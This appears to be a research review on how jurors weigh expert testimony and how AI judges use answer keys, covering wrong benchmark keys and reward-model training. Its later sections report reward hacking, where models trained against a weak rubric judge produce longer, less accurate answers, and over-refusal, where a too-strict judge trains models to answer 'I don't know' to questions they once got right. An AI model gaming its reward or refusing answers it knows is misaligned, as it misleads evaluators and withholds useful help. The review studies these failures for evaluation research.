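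About two-thirds of jurors got this point right on the questionnaire, but some accepted the prosecutor's argument in the recorded deliberations. One said that it "washes away a lot of the defense case".

#### Two mistakes about a match

Another juror spoke of a 99.98% chance that the hairs came from the defendant, which is 1 minus 1/5,072. This is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, which Hans (2025) describes in *Juries Judging Science*, a review of research on juries and scientific evidence. If 50,000 men could have left the hairs, about 10 innocent men would match by chance. With no other evidence, the defendant would be one of about 11 possible sources, so the chance that the hairs were his would be about 9%.

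The defence attorney's fallacy is to ignore the match because other men would match too. But the match narrows 50,000 possible sources to about 11, which could be decisive when combined with other evidence. The last question in the table tests for this mistake. Only half the jurors answered it correctly, and deliberation made no difference.

### Spotting a flawed study

Understanding what an expert says is easier than judging whether the research behind it is sound. McAuliff and Duckworth, in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, tested this with 223 people eligible for jury service. Participants read about a child sexual abuse case in which a defence expert described a study of witnesses' memory and suggestibility. The study was sound in some versions, while in others it lacked a control group, contained a confound, or risked experimenter bias.

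Suppose such a study tests whether leading questions make children misremember an event. Without a control group of children who hear neutral questions, nobody can tell how many would have made mistakes anyway. A confound is another difference between the groups, such as a longer delay before the leading questions. Experimenter bias could arise if the interviewers knew which result the researchers expected and unintentionally encouraged it.

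Participants rated the flawed evidence lower than the sound version only when the flaw was a missing control group. They may have known more about control groups. Hans cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. A confound is also harder to notice, because a confounded study still appears to contain a fair comparison.

Even a flaw that jurors notice may not affect their verdict. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, the quality of a study's methods had no effect on judgments of guilt. But participants read short case summaries online, without deliberation or opposing arguments, and the research presented to them always favoured innocence. The researchers warn against concluding that quality doesn't matter to real verdicts.

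#### Better judgment or more doubt

A remedy can make jurors more sceptical without making them better at judging evidence. Suppose they rate a sound study 7 out of 10 and a flawed one 6. If a remedy lowers those ratings to 5 and 4, jurors trust both studies less but distinguish between them no better. If the ratings become 7 and 3, jurors have become more sensitive to quality. General scepticism reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. Researchers have to test a remedy with both sound and flawed evidence to tell the two effects apart.

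### Tutorials

Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson (2009), in *Improving Jury Understanding and Use of DNA Expert Evidence*, tested a tutorial on 470 Australians eligible for jury service. Participants followed a 35-minute murder trial online. The only strong evidence was DNA on the victim's hands, which matched the defendant's. The chance of a random match was one in a billion.

In six of the seven groups, a DNA expert gave a tutorial of about 18 minutes on DNA profiling and match probabilities, then answered questions about the case. The seventh group had no expert and learned only that the DNA tests were inconclusive.

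| Questions answered correctly | With the expert | Without the expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 questions, before the trial | 24% | 22% |
| The same 19 questions, after the trial | 61% | 38% |
| 10 new questions, after the trial | 66% | 48% |

Jurors who heard the expert clearly learned from the testimony, but it accounts for only about 21 of the 37 percentage points they gained. The group that heard no expert still gained 16 points, perhaps because people remembered the questions or looked up the answers.

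The study doesn't show whether the tutorial made jurors better at telling sound DNA evidence from unsound, because the quality of the evidence never varied. It also can't separate the tutorial's effect from that of the rest of the testimony, since every group with an expert received both. Trust in DNA evidence fell slightly in these groups, but the fall was unrelated to how much jurors had learned, which looks more like general scepticism than better judgment.

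Jurors who knew more after the trial were somewhat less likely to convict, though the difference could be due to chance. The conviction rate was 55% among those who got at least 20 of the 29 questions right and 65% among those who got 16 or fewer right. In the Delaware study, by contrast, jurors who made at least two correct statements when asked to define mitochondrial DNA put the probability of guilt at 74% on average, compared with 55% for those who wrote nothing correct.

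Both patterns could reflect better judgment. Jurors may undervalue a mitochondrial match because they compare it with the more precise nuclear test. They may also overvalue a one-in-a-billion nuclear match, which does not show how the DNA got there. In the Australian trial, the defendant's wife could have carried his DNA to the victim's home. But the better-informed jurors also differed from the others in education, and neither trial had a known correct verdict.

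More knowledge can also increase convictions when the evidence comes from a witness, as the title of *Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions* indicates. That study involved 885 Australians whom courts had called for jury duty and then excused. The conviction rate alone can't show whether teaching jurors improves their judgment.

Jurors were also poor judges of their own learning. Those who found the Australian tutorial easier to follow had learned less, and confidence in a verdict was unrelated to knowledge of DNA. A court can't find out whether a tutorial has worked by asking jurors if they understood it.

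A tutorial also has to be neutral. Hans describes a video about the patent system from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. A small study found that the video greatly increased jurors' knowledge, but some patent lawyers thought it favoured the patent office's view. Jurors who know nothing about patents would have trouble noticing such a bias.

Simpler aids may help too. The Delaware researchers gave some juries notebooks with the experts' slides and a glossary, and gave some a checklist to guide their decisions. Hans reports that jurors with these aids did better. Taking notes and asking questions did not help, possibly because the trial lasted only an hour.

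### Court-appointed experts

Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson also tested whether it matters who calls the expert. The judge introduced her as a court-appointed witness for half of the groups with an expert, and the prosecutor introduced her for the other half. The testimony was otherwise the same.

On average, jurors trusted the expert's evidence slightly more when the judge called her (82%) than when the prosecution did (79%), but the overall conviction rate was about the same. Among jurors who knew little about DNA after the trial, 72% thought the DNA evidence was enough to convict when the prosecution called the expert, compared with 54% when the judge did. Who called the expert did not significantly affect better-informed jurors.

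The less knowledgeable jurors found the prosecution's expert more persuasive, which is surprising because jurors generally trusted the neutral expert more. Their opinion of the evidence changed although the evidence did not, so this isn't a sign of greater sensitivity to quality. The study also didn't include a court-appointed expert with unsound evidence. That would be an important test, because extra trust in a neutral expert does the most harm when the expert is wrong.

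### Opposing experts

In a 2008 study that Hans describes, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps people judge the quality of an expert's research. Community members read a case summary in which a defence expert relied on either good or poor research, and some also received testimony from an opposing expert. Participants noticed the difference in quality, but those who received the opposing testimony were no better at noticing it. They were also more sceptical of the defence expert, even when the research was good.

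Opposing experts can still change how much weight jurors give to evidence. In a 2021 experiment by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett, a defence expert neutralized the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying either that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. An expert who instead discussed the method and its substantial error rates had less effect. An expert's contrary conclusion seems to have swayed jurors more than reasons to doubt the method.

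But in a 2024 experiment, a defence expert who described research on the limits of firearms examinations did reduce the impact of the prosecution's testimony. Neither result shows that jurors became better at recognizing unsound evidence. If the prosecution's evidence was sound, reducing its impact made the jury less accurate.

### Cross-examination

The evidence on cross-examination is mixed. In a 1999 experiment by Kovera and colleagues, cross-examination did not make students more sensitive to flaws in an expert's research. The title of a later paper, *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence* (Austin and Kovera, 2015), indicates a better result for one flaw.

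The result may depend on the content of the questions. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested this with 192 students in 32 juries of six. They heard a case about whether exposure to industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's cancer. One expert described a well-designed study on rats, and the other described a flawed one that had no control group, gave the rats PCBs in a less realistic way, and had not been peer reviewed. The stronger study supported the worker for half the juries and the company for the other half.

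In every version, lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. For half the juries, the lawyer also pointed out the flaws in the weaker study. The table shows how jurors rated each expert's credibility, on a scale from 1 to 6, before and after deliberation.

| Cross-examination | Stronger expert, before | Stronger expert, after | Weaker expert, before | Weaker expert, after |
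| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials, pay and past testimony | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| The same, plus the study's flaws | 4.52 | 5.07 | 4.45 | 3.52 |

Without help from the lawyer, jurors at first rated the weaker expert slightly higher. Where the lawyer had pointed out the flaws, deliberation raised the stronger expert's rating and lowered the weaker one's, leaving a gap of 1.55 points, compared with 0.40 in the other juries. The lawyer's help made jurors more sensitive to the difference in quality between the experts rather than more sceptical of both.

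The effect of deliberation on verdicts is less clear. The researchers combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a score from 1 to 22, where 22 meant complete confidence in the verdict that the better study supported. In their statistical model, deliberation reliably raised scores only when the lawyer had exposed the flaws. But the average score rose by about 1.2 points in both conditions, from 16.3 to 17.5 with the flaws exposed and from 15.3 to 16.5 without.

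Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict the better study supported. About a fifth ran out of time, so about a dozen must have agreed on the wrong verdict. This is hard to reconcile with the high individual scores, unless many jurors went along with a verdict they privately doubted.

The experiment also made the lawyer's job unusually easy, because all the criticisms of method were valid and applied only to the weaker study. In a real trial, the opposing lawyer would try to find fault with the stronger study too. Jurors who cannot spot a confound might be unable to tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. An AI judge that relies on a critic in a debate has the same problem.

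### Credentials and manner

Salerno and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which complicated language made jurors less likely to notice flaws in scientific evidence and more likely to rely on the expert's credentials, pay and record of testifying. Novice markers similarly rely on surface features when they cannot judge an argument.

But jurors sometimes focus more on what experts say than on the experts themselves. In the PCB experiment, 80% of the jurors' 1,642 comments about the experts concerned the substance of the testimony, and only 14% concerned things like credentials, pay or manner.

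Juries that spent a larger share of their discussion on these matters were somewhat more likely to reach the right verdict. Salerno and colleagues suggest that jurors who already recognized the better study used such points to win over the others. The statistical evidence for this is weak. The study gave the two experts similar credentials and pay, so any success of these arguments shows that they persuade people but doesn't show that they are a good guide to the science.

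Real jurors ask about substance too. Arizona lets jurors put questions to witnesses, and Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues examined the questions from 50 civil trials. Jurors asked experts 257 questions, and only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for an expert's conclusions. The questions show that jurors were paying attention to the science, but they don't show whether jurors could tell a good answer from a bad one.

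### Evidence from real trials

Juries look better in studies of real trials than in the experiments. Hans concludes that jurors generally understand the evidence and that failing to understand it seldom leads them to a wrong verdict, even in complex cases.

Some support for the view that jurors understand the evidence comes from asking judges what verdict they would have given. In an American study from 1966, judges agreed with juries in 78% of both criminal and civil cases. If jurors often failed to understand the evidence, agreement should have been lower in difficult cases, but it was about the same as in easy ones.

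Judges and juries would sometimes agree by chance. If each convicted in 75% of criminal cases, they would agree 62.5% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. With 78% agreement, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.41. Judges may also misunderstand the same science as juries. Hans cites a study in which only about 7% of federal judges had majored in science or technology. The agreement is therefore better evidence that juries do as well as the judges who would replace them than that the verdicts are scientifically correct.

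Richard Lempert, a legal scholar, reviewed 13 complex trials that other researchers or journalists had studied. He rated 11 of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible and two as less defensible. In one trade secrets case, the chemistry seemed to baffle the jurors, but nearly all of them favoured sensible verdicts because the outcome did not depend on understanding the chemistry as a scientist would. Understanding the science mattered much more in the PCB experiment, because the verdict depended entirely on which study was better.

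Some of the juries' mistakes came from what the lawyers did or failed to do. In a trial over asbestosis, a lung disease, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the disease gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, and the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. An opposing expert could have supplied that fact, even if such experts don't usually make jurors better at judging research.

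### Choosing between two experts

Judge Learned Hand pointed out in 1901 that courts call experts because jurors lack their knowledge, and then ask the jurors to choose between them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks more generally how a novice can have good reason to believe one of two experts who disagree. Another expert could compare the two experts' claims with what they know about the subject, but a novice either has no opinion on it or does not trust that opinion enough to use it.

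Goldman compares choosing between two scientific experts to choosing between two eyewitnesses. A juror who did not see the crime can find out whether each witness was there and had good eyesight. For experts, similar evidence might include their qualifications, their financial interests, their past accuracy and what other specialists think of them.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes judging experts' reliability from trying to settle the scientific question oneself, and calls the second extremely unpromising because experts' training gives them such an advantage. The experiments mostly support this. Jurors missed confounds and experimenter bias, and before deliberating they rated the weaker PCB expert slightly higher unless a lawyer had explained what was wrong with the study. But they could make some use of the experts' arguments once someone had pointed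 out specific flaws.

The PCB experiment is a poor test of the first approach because the experts had similar credentials and pay, so jurors could not have used these to decide whom to believe. In a real case, knowing that one expert has a long record of accurate work, or that most specialists reject the other's theory, might be very informative. None of these experiments shows how well jurors use such information when it is reliable.

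With a court-appointed expert, jurors would not have to choose between two partisan experts, but they would still need a reason to trust the one the court chose. The closest thing to a simple test of a scientific method may be a record of how often it gives the wrong answer when researchers know the right one. Jurors can see why such a record matters without understanding fingerprint analysis. Yet in Mitchell and Garrett's experiment, testimony about the method and its error rates did less to weaken the fingerprint evidence than another expert's contrary conclusion.

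## Expert answers that are wrong or outgrown

A juror who trusts a court-appointed expert, or a judge who trusts an answer key, adopts the expert's mistakes. The key may have been wrong from the start, or the facts may have changed since someone wrote it. The system under review may also have become more accurate than the expert. Machine translation systems, for example, seem to have become more accurate than some of the human references in the WMT contests.

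### Giving judges a false key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct answer keys with false ones to see whether AI judges would follow them. They tested 13 judges on four sets of short factual questions, including SciQ, a set of science questions.

Most of the false keys came from two kinds of swap. A random swap replaced the key with the answer to another question in the same set, usually one of the same broad type, such as a number for a number. One question asked how many campuses the University of California has, and the swap changed the key from 10 to 126. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. For a question about what Iceland is made up of, it changed the key from "volcanoes" to "glaciers".

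Each judge then marked two responses, one giving the original answer and one matching the false key. The researchers scored the judges on whether they followed the key, so a judge earned credit for passing "126" and failing "10".

On the science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy in following the key fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1% for GPT-4o and from 99.4% to 98.1% for GPT-5.

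#### Obedience is not judgment

These scores measure how accurately a judge followed the false key. If the original keys were correct, every answer that matched a false key was wrong and every answer that contradicted it was right, so a judge's accuracy about the facts is 100% minus its score. On the random swaps, GPT-5 was right about the facts only 4.7% of the time and GPT-4o 50.2%. Qwen 2.5 72B, which followed the false keys least often of the 13 judges on this test, was right 64.9% of the time.

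Following the answer key is useful when the key is more reliable than the judge, for example when it contains a company's own rule or a fact newer than the judge's training data. But when the key is wrong, a judge that follows it rewards a system for repeating the mistake.

The table shows how often four judges passed each kind of answer to the science questions when they had a false key.

| Judge | Random key: passed wrong answers that matched it | Passed correct answers | Plausible key: passed wrong answers that matched it | Passed correct answers |
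| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 99.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% | 94.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 59.2% |

GPT-4o rejected almost every answer when given a random key, including most of the wrong answers, which matched the key, and most of the correct ones, which didn't. A judge can therefore reject answers that match a false key without recognizing the correct ones. Llama and Qwen accepted most of the correct answers, but also many wrong ones.

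#### Why the judges overruled the key

The judges seem to have relied on their prior knowledge. In one test, the researchers took questions on which a judge disagreed with the original key and replaced the key with the judge's own answer. The judge then followed the new key about as well as the original, so it could carry out the instructions when the key matched its own answer. Judges were also more likely to follow a false key on questions about fast-changing facts, where their own knowledge is probably weaker.

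GPT-4o's written reasoning shows the same thing. One question asked about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false key was "Bing Russell". GPT-4o noted that the key was wrong and that the answer repeated it, then marked the answer wrong because the enemy is Shere Khan.

Better instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the key reduced its accuracy loss on the random science swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, because the model had more opportunity to bring in its own knowledge.

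### Plausible keys and absurd ones

In other experiments, judges mostly deferred to false references, including Yeadon and colleagues' altered physics solutions and Krumdick and colleagues' edited finance keys. Judges may reject keys that look absurd and follow keys that look plausible, which would reconcile these results. For example, a manager would know that something was wrong with a key of $78,750 for the telephone lease, because the payments total only $21,000, but would not suspect a key of $7,000.

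The results in the table fit this explanation. When the false key was plausible, all four judges were more likely to pass a wrong answer and less likely to pass a correct one. Lee and colleagues kept only plausible keys that all 13 judges had rejected when asked directly, so the judges often followed keys that they could recognize as false.

But plausibility can't explain everything, since GPT-5 followed nearly all the false keys, including the absurd ones. Training also seems to matter. With random science swaps, accuracy fell by 49.3 points for the ordinary version of Qwen 3 30B, but by only 13.8 for the version trained to reason at length. The judges in the physics study were also newer models, so they might have deferred even to absurd solutions. Neither that study nor the finance study compared plausible references with absurd ones.

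The results from random swaps are also hard to interpret, because an answer that matches an absurd key is absurd too. A judge might reject "Bing Russell" because of the answer rather than the key. Correct answers that contradicted the key provide cleaner evidence. For these, the difference between random and plausible keys was in the expected direction for all four judges, but much smaller for the two GPT models.

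An expert's real mistakes are more likely to resemble the plausible swaps. A judge also most needs a key on questions where it has a mistaken belief or no firm one, so its knowledge offers little protection against a bad key on those questions.

### How often the system is right when it disagrees with the key

Suppose an answer key is right on 90% of questions and an AI system is right on 97%. Assume that each question has one right answer, that the key and the system make mistakes independently, and that they never give the same wrong answer.

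| | System right | System wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key right | 87.3% | 2.7% |
| Key wrong | 9.7% | 0.3% |

If an expert's answer key is right on 90% of questions and an AI system is right on 97%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer, then they agree on 0.9 × 0.97 = 87.3% of questions. A judge who follows the key will therefore score the system at 87.3% instead of 97%. On the 12.7% of questions where the key and the system disagree, the system is right about 76% of the time (9.7/12.7).

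As with an incomplete list of answers, a mismatch is stronger evidence of an error when the system is weaker. If the key is wrong on 10% of questions and the system is right on 60%, they agree on 54% and disagree on 46%. The system is right and the key wrong on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of all questions, or about 13% of the disagreements, so the judge should normally believe the key.

Under these assumptions, once the system is more accurate than the key, it is right more often than the key when the two disagree. We can't tell from the score when this has happened. A score of 87.3% looks worse than the key's accuracy of 90%, but even a perfect system would score only 90%.

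#### When they make the same mistakes

Experts' mistakes are often correlated with those of AI systems. An expert and an AI system may have learned from the same faulty textbook, or the expert may have used an AI model to write the answer key.

Suppose again that, out of 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 100 and the system on 30, but now they give the same wrong answer to 20. The system's other 10 mistakes are on questions that the key gets right. The two agree on 890 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so the system's score rises to 91% although it is no more accurate. The system is right in 80 of the 90 disagreements, or 89%. The 20 shared mistakes are harder to find because the judge sees only that the answers match.

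The effect is different if the key and the system get the same hard questions wrong but give different wrong answers. If all 30 of the system's mistakes are on questions that the key also gets wrong, the two disagree on 100 questions and the system is right on 70 of them. The estimate of 76% can therefore be too high or too low.

### Errors in physicists' own solutions

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for less than $3 each on average.

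Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers marked several more of its answers wrong for differing from the specialists' solutions. After a closer look, they consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. The specialists corrected these errors, and Astra was right in every case. Four such corrections would raise a score from 90% to 98%.

The specialists knew enough to settle these disagreements and had no obvious reason to favour the system over their own work. But if they knew Astra's answer when they rechecked their solutions, it could have influenced them. In a stricter test, another specialist would solve the problem without seeing either answer.

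The specialists' answers and the AI systems' answers could also share mistakes, because some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems. The AI systems sometimes made the same mistake as one another. One problem concerned a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, but the most relevant paper covered five dimensions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used its formulas without adapting them. If the specialist had done the same, the wrong method would have matched the answer key.

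The researchers asked for numbers that would be hard to guess, so two wrong answers would rarely match by chance. Wrong answers can still match if they come from the same wrong formula. Precise numbers can also hide an ambiguity in the question. Two problems didn't specify which convention to use, and the researchers changed the answer key to accept the conventions the systems had chosen.

### Answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

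*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts in many fields. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) kept a question only if leading AI models failed to match its answer key. This removes easy questions, but it also favours questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly won't match the key.

We can estimate the effect with the same arithmetic. Suppose 10% of the submitted keys are wrong and a model answers 60% of the questions correctly. The model disagrees with 46% of the keys, so if the organizers keep only those questions, about 22% of them (10/46) will have wrong keys. With a model that is right on 97%, the share would be about 79% (10/12.7). Better models therefore leave a larger share of wrong keys among the questions kept, unless someone checks the keys carefully. The exam's reviewers did not have to verify solutions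 that would take them more than five minutes.

Later audits found many problems, though they used different standards. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the AI research organization FutureHouse used people and AI tools to compare biology and chemistry answers with published research. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading.

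The exam's organizers also commissioned expert reviews, in which the question writers could respond to objections. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, so the number of answers judged wrong depends partly on whose agreement is required.

#### Two teams and a final decision

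In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. Outside experts first reviewed each question, answer and explanation. Several AI models tried to solve the questions, and the researchers' own experts used the reviews and the models' attempts to decide which items were sound. For items that seemed repairable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections, and the researchers' experts chose one or combined them.

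The researchers confirmed 668 items without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. They also corrected unclear questions and faulty explanations, so not every revised item had a wrong answer key. Items stayed uncertain when, for example, experts could not agree or the question needed unusual assumptions.

One disputed answer key was for a question about speculative decoding, which speeds up language models by having a "draft" model propose words that a "target" model accepts or rejects. The question was how often the target would accept a proposal if both were the same model. The original key was less than 100%, because small numerical differences in the hardware can change the results. The corrected key is exactly 100%, as the mathematics implies. The experts were settling what the question meant as well as who had calculated correctly.

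GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on items where the researchers had corrected the question or the key. Some of this gain may come from their method, which used disagreement with AI models as a sign that an item needed attention. If their experts gave the models' answers too much weight, the new keys could also contain mistakes that the models share.

### What physicists found when they rechecked the failures

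In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physics faculty and graduate researchers, most of them at Yale, checked problems in their own subfields from six physics tests, including the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. For each apparent mistake by GPT-5.6 Sol, they decided whether the fault was in the test, the marking or the model's answer.

| Test | Faulty question or key | Faulty marking | Model's mistake |
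| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 apparent mistakes were the model's, but the model wasn't necessarily right in the rest, because some questions had no single right answer. For example, one CritPt question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

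In one of the marking errors, on PHYBench, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the answer key gave it as √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the marking program gave the model's answer no credit.

The auditors could see the key and the model's answer while they worked, so either could have influenced them. For CritPt, though, the auditors derived their own solutions because the researchers did not have the official ones.

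For four of the tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, the auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. This saved a lot of expert time, but it could not catch mistakes that the model and the answer key shared. The audit is therefore better evidence that the tests underrated the model than that the remaining answers in the keys are correct.

### Finding bad keys without checking every answer

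Checking whether many systems disagree with an answer key can be an easy way to spot possible errors in the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged questions that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. A check of the original exam materials then found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam. Other flagged questions were simply difficult or depended on an image. Outside evidence can help settle such cases, as it did when Feng and colleagues gave their grader notes from Wikipedia.

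Rechecking some of the matches also makes sense, because rechecking only the disagreements would miss every mistake that the key and the system share. In the example with 1,000 questions, they shared 20 mistakes among 910 matching answers. If an expert solved a random 50 of those 910 questions again without seeing the key, the chance of finding at least one shared mistake would be about two in three.

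## Training a model against a judge that holds expert material

In the cases so far, the judge assessed existing work. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model answer many questions, use a judge's verdicts as the reward, and adjust the model to make rewarded answers more likely. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely too, so an error that was rare before training can become the model's usual answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, though it can happen without the model trying to deceive anyone.

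Suppose a judge passes every correct answer and fails nearly every wrong one. The table shows 1,000 attempts at an easier question and 1,000 at a harder one. Training raises the probability of every passed answer by the same factor, until the model gives only answers that the judge passes.

| Question | Correct | Wrong but passed | Wrong and failed | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
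| Easier, before training | 300 | 10 | 690 | 99% |
| Easier, after training | 968 | 32 | 0 | 97% |
| Harder, before training | 5 | 10 | 985 | 99% |
| Harder, after training | 333 | 667 | 0 | 33% |

Before training, the judge is equally accurate on both questions. Afterwards it passes everything, and on the harder question two-thirds of what it passes is wrong. The judge has not changed, but training has removed the wrong answers it could recognize. The result depends on how common correct answers are compared with the wrong answers that pass, which the judge's accuracy before training doesn't measure.

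### Agreement with experts before training

For open-ended work, the judge's expert material is often a rubric. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 weighted criteria. On 101 of the tasks, two experts and three AI judges separately decided whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion. The AI judges' average agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.589.

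With an expert's rubric, the better AI judges agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. But the answers came from models that had not been trained on these judges' verdicts, so the result doesn't show how well the judges would perform once a model had adapted to them. Kappa also doesn't measure whether a judge's mistakes are consistent. Scattered mistakes mostly add noise to the reward, but if a judge accepts the same kind of bad answer every time, training can make such answers common.

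### Training against a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the judges' verdicts using the same rubrics. An automated system had generated the rubrics from reference responses, as a cheaper substitute for rubrics written by experts.

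The researchers looked at newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Measure | Weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Stronger judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
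| New credits that were wrong, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward was at or near its highest when training ended, but the panel's scores had peaked much earlier. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. With the stronger judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together. The same problem occurred with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of the weaker judge's credits that were wrong rose by about 25 percentage points for them too.

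An independent test gave similar results. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weaker judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Training with the weaker judge still improved the model overall on this test, but stopping earlier would have given a higher score.

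The two judges seemed much closer when grading finished answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, and the weaker judge's F1 scores were only about 4 to 6 points lower than the stronger judge's. A modest difference on ordinary answers may therefore become a large one in training, although each setting had only one training run.

#### What the rubric left out

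A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. After the model was trained with the stronger judge in medicine, a panel of three models using the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

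| Quality | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Answers nearly tripled in length during training. A rubric for the telephone lease might likewise give credit for spreading the cost and counting nine months, but deduct nothing for an added false claim about tax.

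The ratings without a rubric are also an imperfect standard. The panel made them without expert material and under instructions to mark down padding and count false claims, so practising doctors might have valued the extra detail more. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. The physicians' rubrics gave more weight to avoiding faults (about 22%), and verdicts based on them agreed with the panel's rubric-free verdicts 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the automated rubrics. This suggests that the physicians covered more of what matters, though the questions also differed.

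### The same judge with and without a reference

Shi and colleagues found that references made training more effective on open-ended tasks, but they measured the improvement with AI judges. Yue and Vance (2026) provide a more direct test in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using short factual questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge passed, 0 for one it failed, and 0.5 for "I don't know". The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, was only slightly larger than the models it trained.

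The table shows scores on new questions from two collections, PopQA and NQ-open. A model that answered everything correctly would score 100, and one that always said "I don't know" would score 50.

| Source of the training reward | Qwen, PopQA | Llama, PopQA | Qwen, NQ-open | Llama, NQ-open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 65.3 | 80.7 | 50.7 | 61.1 |
| Judge without the reference | 65.5 | 81.7 | 50.2 | 61.2 |
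| Same judge with the reference | 72.6 | 85.9 | 61.3 | 65.1 |
| Text matching with the answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 55.1 | 59.8 |

Training achieved almost nothing when the judge lacked the reference. The judge passed 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, so the models learned to answer everything. When the judge had the reference, training raised the models' scores by 4 to 11 points.

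The models mainly learned when to say "I don't know". They learned few new facts from the reference, and those facts corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

The researchers also tried making the judge stricter instead of giving it the reference, but this caused a different failure. When they raised the threshold until the judge passed only 35% of the untrained models' answers, it rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training with this judge, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had answered correctly before training, and Qwen did so for 82%. Neither model did this after training with the reference.

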